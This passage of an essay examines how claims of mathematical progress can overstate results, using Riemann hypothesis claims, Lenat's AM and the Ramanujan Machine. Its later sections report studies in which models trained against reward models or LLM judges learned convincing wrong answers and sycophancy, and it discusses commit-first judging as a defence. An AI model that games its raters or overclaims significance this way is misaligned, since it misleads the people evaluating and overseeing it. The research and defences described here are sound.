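A reader can ask whether the result implies a weaker form of the conjecture, or a consequence of it that mathematicians already wanted. The 7/8 boundary implies both. It is the Riemann hypothesis with 7/8 in place of 1/2, and it improves the bound on the error in counting primes.

Paul Nelson's work on the subconvexity problem, a weaker question about the size of functions like zeta, also has a justified link to the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine introduced it as bringing mathematicians "one step closer to understanding the Riemann hypothesis". Nelson was more careful, and called the hope of learning how the hypothesis works from such problems "a bit of a far-fetched dream".

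The consequence must be one that mathematicians already wanted. Otherwise, a writer could always find an equivalent form of the conjecture with an easy part and prove that part. Every case of an equivalent form follows from the conjecture, including the automatic cases in the example with powers of 10, and so does every theorem about the zeros of zeta's Jensen polynomials.

A test that is harder to evade checks if the method also works where the conjecture fails. Farmer's $X_{10}$ provides such a case for the Riemann hypothesis. The reasoning that gives real zeros at large shifts also works for $X_{10}$, so it can't be enough to prove the hypothesis. The parity fact presented as a contribution to Goldbach's conjecture fails the same test. It also holds for the primes that are one more than a multiple of 4, even though many even numbers are not sums of two such primes, since those sums are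 never multiples of 4.

A correct proof of a zero-free strip, by contrast, has to use something special about zeta. The Davenport–Heilbronn function, a standard counterexample, has the same kind of symmetry but has zeros with real part greater than 1. A proof could use the fact that zeta, unlike the Davenport–Heilbronn function, is a product with one factor for each prime.

A method that works on both kinds of function may still be useful. Number theorists constantly rely on zeta's symmetry, for example. The test shows only that a proof of the conjecture needs something more.

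It also helps with results that sound like half a proof. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that a certain number $\Lambda$, the de Bruijn–Newman constant, is at most 0. Rodgers and Tao proved that $\Lambda$ is at least 0, which was a conjecture in its own right. If the hypothesis were proved, $\Lambda$ would equal 0, and a writer could truthfully say that Rodgers and Tao had established half of that equation, even though their result made no progress towards the other half. Dobner later extended their result to a wide class of functions, most of which violate their own version of the hypothesis, by a method that needs no information about the zeros.

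The reader can also ask which remaining step became easier. After the 2019 theorem, anyone trying to use Jensen polynomials still had to deal with every degree above $2 \cdot 10^{17}$ at shift 0.

Asking whether a result brings a famous conjecture closer to proof matters most when the result does establish a weaker form of it. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased Claude model had proved that a larger share of the Riemann zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line than anyone had shown before. This is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all of them do. But the result doesn't restrict where the remaining zeros are, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the hypothesis no closer to being solved. Anthropic itself presented the result as a byproduct of a failed attempt at the hypothesis.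 Mentioning the hypothesis was justified to describe what had been proved about the zeros, but would not have been justified to suggest progress towards a full proof.

When the manuscript on the 7/8 boundary appeared, Dunn said it was too early to tell whether the work would help with the full hypothesis. Less than two months later, a proof existed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge's argument adapts one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler setting. Thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge's timeline of the advances starts with a "Stepanov determinant" that OpenAI announced on 6 October. OpenAI's release may therefore have made a step easier, but the name alone doesn't show whether that step came from the 7/8 manuscript.

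Mathematicians are still working out how the proof works. Rubinstein has published a 15-step explanation of the central argument. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarises it and lists elliptic curves, complex multiplication and theta functions as ingredients, but doesn't mention Jensen polynomials. Their absence is what Farmer's critique would lead a reader to expect, although the success of one route does not prove that another was hopeless. The proof of the hypothesis also implies, by Pólya's equivalence, that all of zeta's Jensen polynomials have only real zeros.

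These tests take knowledge and time. Farmer's critique appeared the year after the theorem, and he had to construct a new function and compute with it. Someone rating drafts for a developer, or an LLM judge that sees only an abstract, is unlikely to do the same. Either could instead require the writer to name the weaker statement that the result implies, and a nearby case in which the conjecture is false and the argument fails. An AI system might well make up a plausible answer, but the answer would be a mathematical claim that somebody could check.

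## Suggestive names and selective generality

Mathematicians can write a paper without mentioning a famous conjecture, but they have to name every new concept and choose a level of generality for every theorem. An evocative name or a broad statement isn't a warning sign in itself, because good ones are useful, as Poincaré and Thurston argued. The reader has to check whether the definition and the proof support the impression that the name or statement gives.

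### What a name adds to a definition

A definition settles which objects a word covers, but readers also bring associations from the word's other uses, and the definition may support none of them. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers were giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes his advice to call a program's main loop "G0034" instead and see whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

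*Truly Part of You*, an essay that takes up McDermott's argument, repeats another of his examples. A program can store the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking the label "HAPPINESS" to the label "STATE-OF-MIND". If the programmer renames the second label "G1073", the program contains exactly what it did before, but a reader can no longer supply the meaning from the label's name and learns only that happiness is a G1073.

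Mathematics has better protection against suggestive names, because a proof can use only what the definition says. Nobody could prove anything about the "parity rigidity principle" by citing deep theorems just because their names also contain "rigidity". But a proof doesn't establish a theorem's significance, so the theorem's name can still affect how significant readers think it is.

### What Lenat's AM discovered

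Lenat's AM, the program he wrote before EURISKO, became famous for rediscovering numbers, prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) partly rebuilt the program and traced how it got to numbers from its starting concepts of sets and lists.

Lenat gave AM a test for whether two lists were equal. The test took an element from the first list, checked that the second list had it too, removed it from both, and repeated. AM loosened the test by dropping the check. The new version removed one element from each list until one of them ran out, so it tested only whether the lists had the same length.

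A heuristic called CANONIZE then looked for an operation that would make any two lists of the same length equal. The operation it found replaced every element with the symbol T, so that (cat, dog, fish) became (T, T, T). AM called the resulting class "BAGS-OF-Ts", and Lenat renamed it "Numbers".

The name "Numbers" is partly deserved. A row of Ts can represent a whole number, and joining (T, T) to (T, T, T) gives five Ts, which is addition. But the name also suggests that AM had a concept of what all collections of three things have in common. Haase points out that AM only had a particular list standing for each size, and that Lenat supplied the connection when he chose the name.

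Haase admits that this could sound like a philosophical complaint, and he adds a practical one. CANONIZE could recognise only a handful of ways to sort lists into groups, all fixed in advance, and it could do nothing further with the lists of Ts. AM used it once. A reader who hears that a program has discovered numbers might expect it to go on to remainders or fractions by the same kind of step, but CANONIZE could not produce either.

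The name "prime numbers" is different because the definition fully supports it. One of AM's heuristics was to look at extreme values of a known function. Lenat explains that when AM applied it to the divisors of a number, it defined the numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes. The same heuristic also led AM to define the numbers with one divisor, with three divisors and with unusually many. AM had a definition and some examples, while a mathematician reading this list would recognise the primes at once and bring to them everything else known about them.

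AM then restricted addition to primes and found that the sums covered the even numbers, which is Goldbach's conjecture. It had no way to determine that this famous conjecture had gone unproved for more than two centuries.

### Ritchie and Hanna's critique, and the reply

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, used Lenat's program to illustrate a wider fault in AI research, where large programs behave impressively but their theoretical content is unclear. Their introduction, which Partridge (1990) reprinted in *AM*, describes researchers whose written theory does not match the program in detail and who avoid drawing attention to the difference.

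Lenat had described AM's control structure as simply taking the top task from a list and trying to carry it out. Ritchie and Hanna objected that some of the rules were mixed into the code that was supposed to apply them, and that some published rules depended on undefined phrases such as "structurally similar". Procedures that Lenat had not explained might therefore have done much of the discovery. Another rule raised the priority of any task involving a concept that the user had recently mentioned, so if Lenat recognised the primes and asked about them, AM would spend more time on them.

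Lenat agreed that the published descriptions were sloppy in places. He said that the program had contained about 150 rules, and that his thesis listed more than 240 because he had split large blocks of code into separate rules for the reader. He maintained that he had described the control structure correctly but had not explained the rules in enough detail.

He and John Seely Brown gave a more interesting answer in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*, also from 1984. They attributed AM's success to Lisp, the programming language it used to represent concepts. Many ideas in elementary mathematics correspond to very short Lisp programs, so a small change to one often produces another meaningful idea. For example, AM got from equal lists to lists of equal length by deleting one instruction. They accepted that any system that produced enough short Lisp programs would produce some that an observer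 could interpret as equally sophisticated concepts. They thought this was a discovery in itself, and suggested looking for languages that would do the same for other subjects.

This reply credits AM's starting point rather than its judgement. If meaningful concepts are common among short programs, a system needs little insight to produce some, and the person who recognises and names them does much of the selecting.

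Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, proposed a rival explanation of AM's performance and set out to test it. He suspected that AM's operations generated a space so dense in interesting concepts that even a search without heuristics would find them with a tolerable amount of search. He thought Lisp didn't matter either, because AM rarely made a new concept by altering the code of an old one. As early evidence, he cited a brute-force program by a student, Weimin Shen, that had found addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and other operations. His list doesn't include primes or Goldbach's conjecture, so heuristics may still have mattered for AM's most famous results. Dietterich also complained that Lenat had by then offered three explanations and that nobody had tested any of them properly.

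AM is evidence about how people read a program's mathematics, but it was not trained on readers' ratings and did not pick the name "Numbers". Lenat wrote large blocks of code to choose names in AM and EURISKO, but the code mostly joined old names together, and a person often had to supply a more evocative one. A language model doesn't need this help because it has learned from its training data how mathematicians name things. It could generate fifty names for one definition and keep the one a reward model scored highest.

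### The Ramanujan Machine

A more recent dispute concerns the name of a whole system. *The Ramanujan Machine* (Raayoni et al., 2019), which appeared in *Nature* in 2021, presented software that conjectures formulas for constants such as $\pi$ and $e$. The software is named after Srinivasa Ramanujan, who wrote down thousands of striking formulas, many without proof.

The formulas are continued fractions, in which each denominator contains a further fraction. One of the conjectures is

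$$\frac{24}{\pi^2} = 2 + \cfrac{8 \cdot 1^4}{16 + \cfrac{8 \cdot 2^4}{44 + \cfrac{8 \cdot 3^4}{86 + \cdots}}}$$

The numbers 2, 16, 44 and 86 are the values of $2 + 7n(n+1)$ for $n = 0, 1, 2, 3$, and the numerators are $8n^4$. Cutting the fraction off after each stage gives 2, 2.5, 2.4231, 2.4328 and 2.4316, which approach $24/\pi^2 \approx 2.4317$.

The software has two ways to find such formulas. One, the meet-in-the-middle algorithm, stores the values of many simple expressions in a constant such as $\pi$, computes the values of many continued fractions, and looks for matches. Replies to reviewers in the *Peer Review File*, which *Nature* published with the paper, describe typical searches with about 100 million expressions on one side and 10 million continued fractions on the other. That makes $10^{15}$ pairs, and if the values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, roughly 100,000 of them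 would agree to ten decimal places by luck. So the software recomputes each match with far more digits, because luck is not a realistic explanation for agreement to a hundred digits.

The other algorithm works by adjusting the coefficients. It starts from many points, moves each one to reduce the gap between the two sides, and pushes the points apart so that they don't all end up at the same solution. It then looks for whole-number coefficients, but most starting points don't yield any.

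Neither algorithm proves anything, as the abstract states. The abstract also describes the work as "trying to play the role of intuition of great mathematicians of the past".

### Which of the formulas were new

The number theorist Frank Calegari attacked the project in a blog post on 17 July 2019, less than three weeks after the first preprint. The post's web address calls the machine "an intellectual fraud". In *Ramanujan Machine* (Selsam and Commelin, 2021), a short discussion among Lean users, Johan Commelin linked to the post and criticized the project more mildly. He found the work interesting but thought its authors had completely overhyped their results, and he regretted that this harmed mathematicians' opinion of AI in research.

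Zeilberger (2021), in *The Ramanujan Machine is a Harbinger of Mathematics becoming a Science again*, defended the Ramanujan Machine. He reports, without naming the critic, the charge that there was "nothing new" and that everything followed from Gauss and Euler. That charge is about the formulas, and readers can check much of it using the *Peer Review File*.

Referee 1 had a similar complaint. The manuscript labelled many formulas "new and proven", although the proofs were often just special cases of a continued fraction due to Gauss. The referee's example was a formula for $4/(\pi - 2)$. A classical continued fraction for $4/\pi$ and an expansion of $4/(\pi-2)$ show how close such results can be:

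$$\frac{4}{\pi} = 1 + \cfrac{1^2}{3 + \cfrac{2^2}{5 + \cfrac{3^2}{7 + \cdots}}}, \qquad \frac{4}{\pi - 2} = 3 + \cfrac{1 \cdot 3}{5 + \cfrac{2 \cdot 4}{7 + \cfrac{3 \cdot 5}{9 + \cdots}}}.$$

The odd numbers differ only in their starting point, and the numerators are $n^2$ in one and $n(n+2) = (n+1)^2 - 1$ in the other. Both are cases of one general formula.

The authors replied in 2020 that by "new" they had meant that nobody had published the formula in that form. They agreed that many of the formulas for $\pi$ were easy to prove once found, and said that a different group of results had led them to submit to *Nature*. Their reply sorts the formulas roughly as follows.

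| Results | Already in the literature? | Status in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered formulas | Yes, in the same or an equivalent form | Known, and useful as a check on the method |
| The simpler new formulas, including many for $\pi$ | Not in that form | Proofs proposed within weeks or months, some of them special cases of Gauss's formula |
| Formulas for $\pi^2$, $\zeta(3)$ and Catalan's constant | The authors found none | Unproven |
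| Infinite families by Dougherty-Bliss and Zeilberger that extend some of the conjectures | No | Proved |

So the charge that everything followed from Gauss was fair for much of the second row, which contains the software's first results, but too strong for the third. Zeilberger reports that the critics' side later picked a conjecture labelled "unproved" and found a proof, which was far from trivial and used fairly sophisticated analysis. In February 2021 he thought some of the conjectures were still unproved.

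Zeilberger also had a stake in the argument, because his own group had built on the conjectures and the authors cited that work as evidence of their impact. His main defence does not depend on the formulas being new. He compares the critics to someone who is unimpressed by a chess-playing dog because he can usually beat it. He considers it an achievement that a machine with no prior knowledge rediscovered results that took Euler and Gauss some effort.

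How impressive that is depends on how hard the search was. Referee 1 argued that the space of these continued fractions is small enough for trying everything to work well, whereas most mathematical problems have much larger spaces. The authors answered that these continued fractions can represent many of the standard functions in mathematics, and that their code could search other structures too. Both points can be true, because a formula can express a great deal and still be easy to find by enumeration when its coefficients are small.

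### What the referees did

The other referees were much more positive. Referee 2 recommended publication after revisions. Referee 3 called the paper "seminal", and Referee 4, who joined for the revised version, called the work "original and mathematically significant". These experts disagreed enormously about the significance of the same system. We can't tell from the reports whether the name influenced any of them, since nobody reviewed the paper under a plainer title.

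Referee 1's objections did change the mathematics. The referee had suggested looking for more efficient ways to compute constants, and the authors had not considered this before. They went back to Catalan's constant,

$$G = 1 - \frac{1}{3^2} + \frac{1}{5^2} - \frac{1}{7^2} + \cdots \approx 0.916,$$

and found continued fractions that beat the best formula they knew of for computing it, measured by digits gained per term with an allowance for the cost of each term.

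They also improved a record for approximating $G$ by fractions. The record measures the largest $\mu$ for which some explicit sequence of fractions $p/q$ converges to $G$ with

$$\left|G - \frac{p}{q}\right| < \frac{1}{q^{\mu}}.$$

Earlier work had proved a value of about 0.524 and conjectured 0.554. The new formula gives about 0.567.

The authors defended these results by citing Roger Apéry's proof that $\zeta(3)$ is irrational, which used a continued fraction, and said that their work on Catalan's constant went in the same direction. If $G$ were equal to a fraction $a/b$, any other fraction $p/q$ would differ from it by at least $1/(bq)$. To contradict this and prove $G$ irrational, a sequence of fractions needs $\mu$ above 1. Raising $\mu$ from 0.554 to 0.567 beats a record that other mathematicians had worked on, which is a real contribution, but it doesn't prove a weaker form of irrationality.

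A friend of Zeilberger's considered the name "Ramanujan Machine" "over the top". Zeilberger replied that Ramanujan excelled at making interesting conjectures, which the machine also makes. The paper gives the algorithms themselves neutral names, "MITM-RF" and "Descent&Repel". With these names, the claim that MITM-RF conjectures formulas without proving them is still true and interesting, but it is much harder to believe that a program that tries ten million formulas and compares digits plays the role of a great mathematician's intuition.

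The software produced only formulas. People chose the name and wrote the claims, as with AM, so the dispute is not an example of a system overclaiming. It does show that mathematicians can disagree for years over how much credit correct results deserve, even when the formulas are public.

### Breadth that costs nothing

Generality can mislead in a similar way, because readers tend to assume that a broad statement covers a lot and was hard to prove. Sometimes both are true. The theorem of Griffin and colleagues on Jensen polynomials applied to many sequences, and one application settled an open conjecture about partitions. The statement about subgroups of index 2 also covers many cases, but its proof is an exercise.

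Continued fractions offer an even cheaper kind of breadth. Multiplying each whole-number term outside the numerators by $c$, and each numerator by $c^2$, multiplies the value of the whole fraction by $c$. The classical formula for $4/\pi$ with $c = 2$ becomes

$$\frac{8}{\pi} = 2 + \cfrac{4}{6 + \cfrac{16}{10 + \cfrac{36}{14 + \cdots}}}$$

A writer could multiply one continued fraction formula for $1/\pi$ by different numbers and announce "an infinite family of continued fractions for multiples of $1/\pi$". The family is infinite, but every member comes from the same formula. For the same reason, the number of formulas a program finds can be much larger than the number of discoveries. *The Ramanujan Machine* allows for this by counting a result as known if an equivalent form was found in the literature.

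### A theory of constants

A generalisation can also be empty, in the sense that it adds no cases except trivial ones. Analysts often limit how quickly a function $f$ can change by requiring that

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \leq C\,|x - y|^a$$

for all $x$ and $y$ in some interval, where $C$ and $a$ are positive constants. With $a = 1/2$ the condition allows $\sqrt{x}$, which is infinitely steep at 0. With $a = 1$ it allows any function whose slope stays within fixed limits. Functions that satisfy the condition for some $a$ between 0 and 1 are important in analysis, and a writer who wanted a more general theory might drop the upper limit and treat every positive $a$.

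Suppose that $a$ is greater than 1. Dividing by $|x - y|$ gives

$$\left|\frac{f(x) - f(y)}{x - y}\right| \leq C\,|x - y|^{a-1}.$$

As $y$ approaches $x$, the right side approaches 0, so the derivative of $f$ is 0 at every point. A function with zero derivative throughout an interval is constant.

This can also be shown without calculus. When $a = 2$ and $C = 1$, $f$ can change by at most 1 in a single step of length 1. If the same distance is split into ten steps of length 0.1, $f$ can change by at most 0.01 in each, or 0.1 in total. With a thousand steps, the total change is at most 0.001. More steps bring this limit as close to 0 as we like, so the total change must be 0.

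The new part of the theory therefore covers only constant functions. A paper about it could still contain many true theorems, such as that functions with $a = 3$ are infinitely differentiable and that the product of two such functions is another. Lean would accept the proofs. The abstract could accurately describe the paper as extending a classical theory from exponents up to 1 to all positive exponents.

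This example is easy for an analyst to catch. In a more specialised subject, it might take pages of argument to show that the conditions in a definition rule out everything interesting, and the author might miss this too.

A condition that is empty in one setting can be useful in another, though. The argument above needs an interval, so that one can get from $x$ to $y$ in small steps. The Cantor set has gaps everywhere. It consists of the numbers between 0 and 1 that can be written in base 3 using only the digits 0 and 2. Define $f$ on this set by changing every 2 to a 1 and reading the result in base 9. If $x$ and $y$ first differ in the $k$th digit, they are at least $3^{-k}$ apart, while $f(x)$ and $f(y)$ differ by at most

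$$\frac{1}{9^k} + \frac{1}{9^{k+1}} + \cdots = \frac{9}{8} \cdot \frac{1}{9^k} \leq \frac{9}{8}\,|x - y|^2.$$

So $f$ satisfies the condition with $a = 2$ and is not constant. A paper on exponents above 1 would therefore not be empty if it worked with sets like this one, and a scorer that had learned to treat "exponent greater than 1" as a sign of emptiness would misjudge it.

### Answering the easy version of a problem

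A writer can also make a result look stronger by giving it a broader title than the proof supports. Open problems are often stated briefly, and a brief statement can have an easy literal reading that the person who posed it did not intend. A writer can prove the easy version and report it under the problem's name.

Sums of powers give a good example. In the 1990s, Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li studied which lists of whole numbers let you write every sufficiently large number as a sum of their powers, using each power at most once. For the list 3, 4, 7, the question seems to be whether every large number is a sum of different powers of 3, 4 and 7, but it is unclear whether 1 counts as a power. Since 1 equals $3^0$, $4^0$ and $7^0$, a literal reader might allow it three times.

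With the three 1s, the problem is easy. Write the powers in increasing order: 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. If each entry is at most one more than the sum of all the entries before it, every positive whole number is a sum of entries. To check this, let $m$ be the next entry. For each base $d$, the powers already on the list are $1, d, \ldots, d^{e-1}$, where the next power $d^e$ is at least $m$. Their sum is

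$$\frac{d^e - 1}{d - 1} \geq \frac{m - 1}{d - 1}.$$

Adding this up for the bases 3, 4 and 7 gives at least $(m-1)\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{6}\right) = m - 1$, which is exactly enough. The same argument works for every list of bases $d$ for which the fractions $1/(d-1)$ add up to at least 1.

Without the 1s, each base contributes 1 less, so the guaranteed sum drops to $m - 4$ and the proof fails. There are now gaps. For instance, 15 is not a sum of different numbers from 3, 4, 7 and 9. The easy proof doesn't address the harder question of whether the gaps eventually stop for every such list whose members have no common factor.

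Publishing the easy answer can still be useful, if only to show that the problem needs a more careful statement. But a title such as "A solution to a problem of Erdős on sums of powers" would overclaim unless it added that the proof allows 1. Formal verification wouldn't catch this, because the Lean statement would match the easy reading. If a system is rewarded for any accepted proof of a listed problem, proving easy readings takes the least work.

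### Testing a name or a generalisation

A reader can apply McDermott's test to mathematics by replacing a name with a neutral label wherever it appears, including the title and abstract, and checking which claims are still convincing. If the name is a good one, the claims hold up. If every textbook called a group a G0034, the subject would be harder to learn, but a theorem about every G0034 would still apply to symmetries and to the integers under addition. Replacing "parity rigidity principle" with a label leaves only a fact about odd numbers.

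The test applies to claims about the work and shouldn't determine the wording of the finished paper. It can also be too lenient. "AM found the class of numbers with exactly two divisors" is accurate and neutral, but a reader who recognises the primes will still make the associations the new wording was meant to remove.

A reader can test a generalisation by asking the writer for an instance that the earlier theorem didn't cover. For Hölder exponents above 1, the only such functions on an interval are constants, but there are nonconstant examples on the Cantor set. Somebody should also have had a reason to care about the instance. Otherwise, the continued fraction for $8/\pi$ obtained by doubling the one for $4/\pi$ would pass the test.

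The reader can then compare the proofs. If the old argument works word for word in the general case, generalizing the result probably took little effort. The comparison is just as useful for an open problem with several readings, because a proof that fails when the 1s are removed does not address the harder version.

A generalisation can be valuable even if its proof is unchanged. Furstenberg's analogy between evenly spaced numbers and ergodic theory was valuable partly because it let mathematicians use known methods in a new area. Noticing that an old proof applies to something people had been unable to handle can be a significant discovery. A generalisation should therefore get more credit for covering a new case that mathematicians wanted than for changing the proof, and one that does neither deserves little credit for its breadth.

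## What assistant models have learned from being rated

People, not programs, chose most of the names and titles in those disputes. To see what a system does when its own reward depends on a rating, we have to look at assistant models, which answer questions and follow instructions. Their raters judged answers rather than the significance of new theorems, so these models provide only indirect evidence about mathematical overclaiming, even when the questions were mathematical.

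*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) cites two earlier findings on this problem. In a 2023 study of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, Sharma and colleagues found that people, and models trained to predict people's preferences, sometimes choose a convincingly written answer over a correct one. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people who evaluated them. The models' wrong answers became more convincing, but the models did not become more accurate.

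### What reward models and LLM judges favour

Most training now relies on reward models or LLM judges instead of people, so a trained model can exploit their preferences as well as human ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how these automated raters respond to five features of style: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness.

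For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each one to contain more of the feature. For example, a plain answer might say that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure, and the jargon version that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". The model then rewrote the new version to reverse the change, so that both answers in each pair had been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature. Three people compared each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human preference. Four reward models and three LLM judges compared the same kinds of pairs.

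On average, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 percent of comparisons. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The LLM judges chose the more sycophantic answer in about 75 to 85 percent of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

A strong preference for a feature isn't always a mistake. The reward models chose the list-formatted answer 89.5 percent of the time, but people usually preferred the lists too, and the models' choices differed from people's in only about 15 percent of pairs. A good definition in a mathematics paper presents the same difficulty, because some of the credit it gets for presentation is deserved.

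Part of the explanation seems to lie in the data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the human comparisons used to train the four reward models. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4 percent of the time. This is a slight lean, and it may exist only because people who know a subject use its vocabulary. But the usual way of fitting a reward model can turn a slight lean into a firm rule. Suppose that two answers are identical except for the jargon, and that the fitted model reproduces the 54.4 percent exactly. Then

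$$R(\text{jargon}) - R(\text{plain}) = \ln\frac{0.544}{0.456} \approx 0.18.$$

The reward model still gives the two answers nearly even odds of being preferred, since their scores differ by only 0.18. But a developer who keeps the higher-scoring answer will keep the one with jargon every time. Training a model to raise its score also favors jargon.

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced these biases by adding training pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was labeled the worse one. The reward models' average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and they did about as well as before on a general test of their quality.

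Vagueness may be the most relevant of the five features. The test of vagueness used questions about research on language processing. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise vague statements less because vague statements are harder to prove false. Promotional language in mathematics is also hard to prove false. However, their experiment tested only the raters, so it doesn't show what a model trained against those raters would write.

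### Wrong answers that become more convincing

Zhou trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to answer problems from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with known numerical answers. The model wrote several answers to each training problem and then judged them itself. Training made the answers it had accepted more likely and the ones it had rejected less likely. Zhou used the correct answers only to check the results.

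After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94 percent of the answers to the 1,319 test problems, up from 72 percent. But only about 20 percent of the answers were correct, compared with 21 percent before training.

In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones and kept everything else the same. Accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed, so the inflation came from the judge's reward, not the training method.

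The size of the gap depends on how often the model is wrong. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are correct, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge accepts a share $p = a(1-m) + (1-a)f$ of all answers, so

$$p - a = (1-a)f - am \leq 1 - a.$$

With $a$ near 0.20, the gap can be at most about 0.80, and after training it was 0.74. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. When the model could reason, it started with 84 percent accuracy on a related set of problems, and the gap after training was only about 0.09. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that the model already answered correctly 89 percent of the time, the judge didn't overrate the model at all.

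So the dramatic result applies to models working on problems they mostly get wrong. Today's best models don't find school arithmetic hard, and for a research theorem, Lean can replace the judge of correctness. But the inequality holds for any judge that says yes or no, including one asked whether a theorem is significant, with $a$ as the share of theorems that really are. Since nearly all true statements are insignificant, $1 - a$ could be close to 1, which would allow ratings to be heavily inflated. The inequality gives only an upper limit, and it doesn't predict that training would reach it. Nobody could repeat Zhou's audit for significance without an answer key.

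### Second opinions

A developer might hope that other judges would catch what the first one misses. Zhou showed the same answers to judges built on models from other companies, which had played no part in the training. Before training, a judge based on Meta's Llama accepted 48 percent of the wrong answers, and afterwards 57 percent. A judge based on Google's Gemma went from 76 to 92 percent. Even a panel that accepted an answer only if three judges from different families all agreed let through 65 percent of the wrong answers after training, up from 44 percent. (These panel figures are averages over three training runs.)

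The model had therefore moved towards errors that look right to judges in general, not just to one judge. As with the sixteen drafts, adding a second judge helped little because the judges reacted alike. The accepted errors were also shorter on average than before, so length alone doesn't explain why the judges accepted them.

Zhou found a similar pattern without any training. A smaller Qwen3 model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, and a judge picked the one it rated highest. Of the chosen programs, 29 percent passed hidden tests, compared with 27 percent for a single attempt. The judge's acceptance rate rose much more, so the gap between it and the true pass rate grew from 0.20 to 0.59.

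However, exploitation appeared in only three of five runs when the training experiment was repeated with a Gemma model. Acceptance clearly rose in those three runs with no change in accuracy, while the other two showed no such rise.

### Better judges and worse ones

How much training inflates the rating also depends on the judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on the same school problems against several judges, which were separate models that stayed fixed during training. The table shows results for the smaller model, with half a billion parameters, on 200 problems it had not trained on.

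| Source of the reward | Correct before training | Correct after 150 steps | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 judge, 1 billion parameters | 33% | 2% | 62% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 1.5 billion | 33% | 9% | 68% | 100% |
| Llama judge, 3 billion | 33% | 11% | 60% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 3 billion | 33% | 25% | 57% | 91% |
| OLMo-2 judge, 7 billion | 33% | 21% | 59% | 94% |
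| Llama judge, 8 billion | 33% | 30% | 60% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 7 billion | 33% | 33% | 47% | 58% |
| The correct answer, with no judge | 33% | 32% | – | – |

By the end of training with the weakest judge, almost all of the model's answers were wrong, yet the judge accepted almost all of them. With the strongest Qwen judge, accuracy held steady and acceptance rose by only 11 points. In each family of models, training fooled the larger judge less than the smaller one. Size alone didn't explain the differences across families, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters varied widely in how much they were fooled.

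The judges may not be the reason this model failed to improve. The last row shows that it didn't improve detectably even when Wang rewarded it only for correct answers, so it may have been too weak to learn much in such a short training run. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained about 5 percentage points when correct answers earned the reward. With the judges, its average accuracy never rose more than 4 points above where it started. The judges do seem to explain that model's lack of improvement.

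The errors that went undetected were ordinary. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. The strongest Qwen judge accepted the answer. A reader skimming a tidy solution could easily miss the same error.

Wang's study is small, with two to four runs for each combination of model and judge. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 performed all the computations and wrote the manuscript, which Wang then checked. The main finding agrees with Zhou's, but both studies tested small models on school arithmetic.

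### Making the judge answer first

Zhou found that the judge accepted far fewer wrong answers on these problems when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. When told only to recompute the answer and reject it if uncertain, the judge accepted 72 percent of the wrong answers in a sample of 128 test problems. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted 1.2 percent. The judge could already solve the problems, but seeing a plausible answer made it more likely to agree.

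The defence depends on the quality of the judge's own answer. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested it on programming tasks by repeatedly generating programs and keeping the two that scored best. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the programs and Claude Opus 4.8 judged them. Both are far more capable than the models in the school experiments. On a task that involved merging overlapping intervals of numbers, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 in another received high scores from an ordinary judge but failed a hidden set of tests, while no programs did so when the judge had answered first.

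On another task, reading lengths of time from text, the judge's own solution was wrong. The number of highly rated but faulty programs then rose from 37 to 50 in one run and from 41 to 75 in the other. Two more tasks showed no problem under either kind of judge, because the generating model solved them correctly from the start. The study is small, with four tasks and one author, but it shows that selection can favour wrong answers even when both models are recent and capable.

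Neither version of the defence transfers easily to significance, because both need a task whose answer the judge can work out alone and then compare with the one submitted. Gozel left judges of subjective tasks out of the comparison because committing to an answer in advance has no clear meaning there. A judge could rate the bare statement of a theorem before reading the introduction, as in Gangloff's study, but a judge with poor taste in theorems would then train the writing model to share that taste.

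### Criteria that a sentence can satisfy

For questions without a single right answer, developers increasingly use a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a weight for each. A judge marks each criterion as met or not met. The score is the total weight of the criteria that the answer meets, including negative weights for faults, divided by the total of the positive weights:

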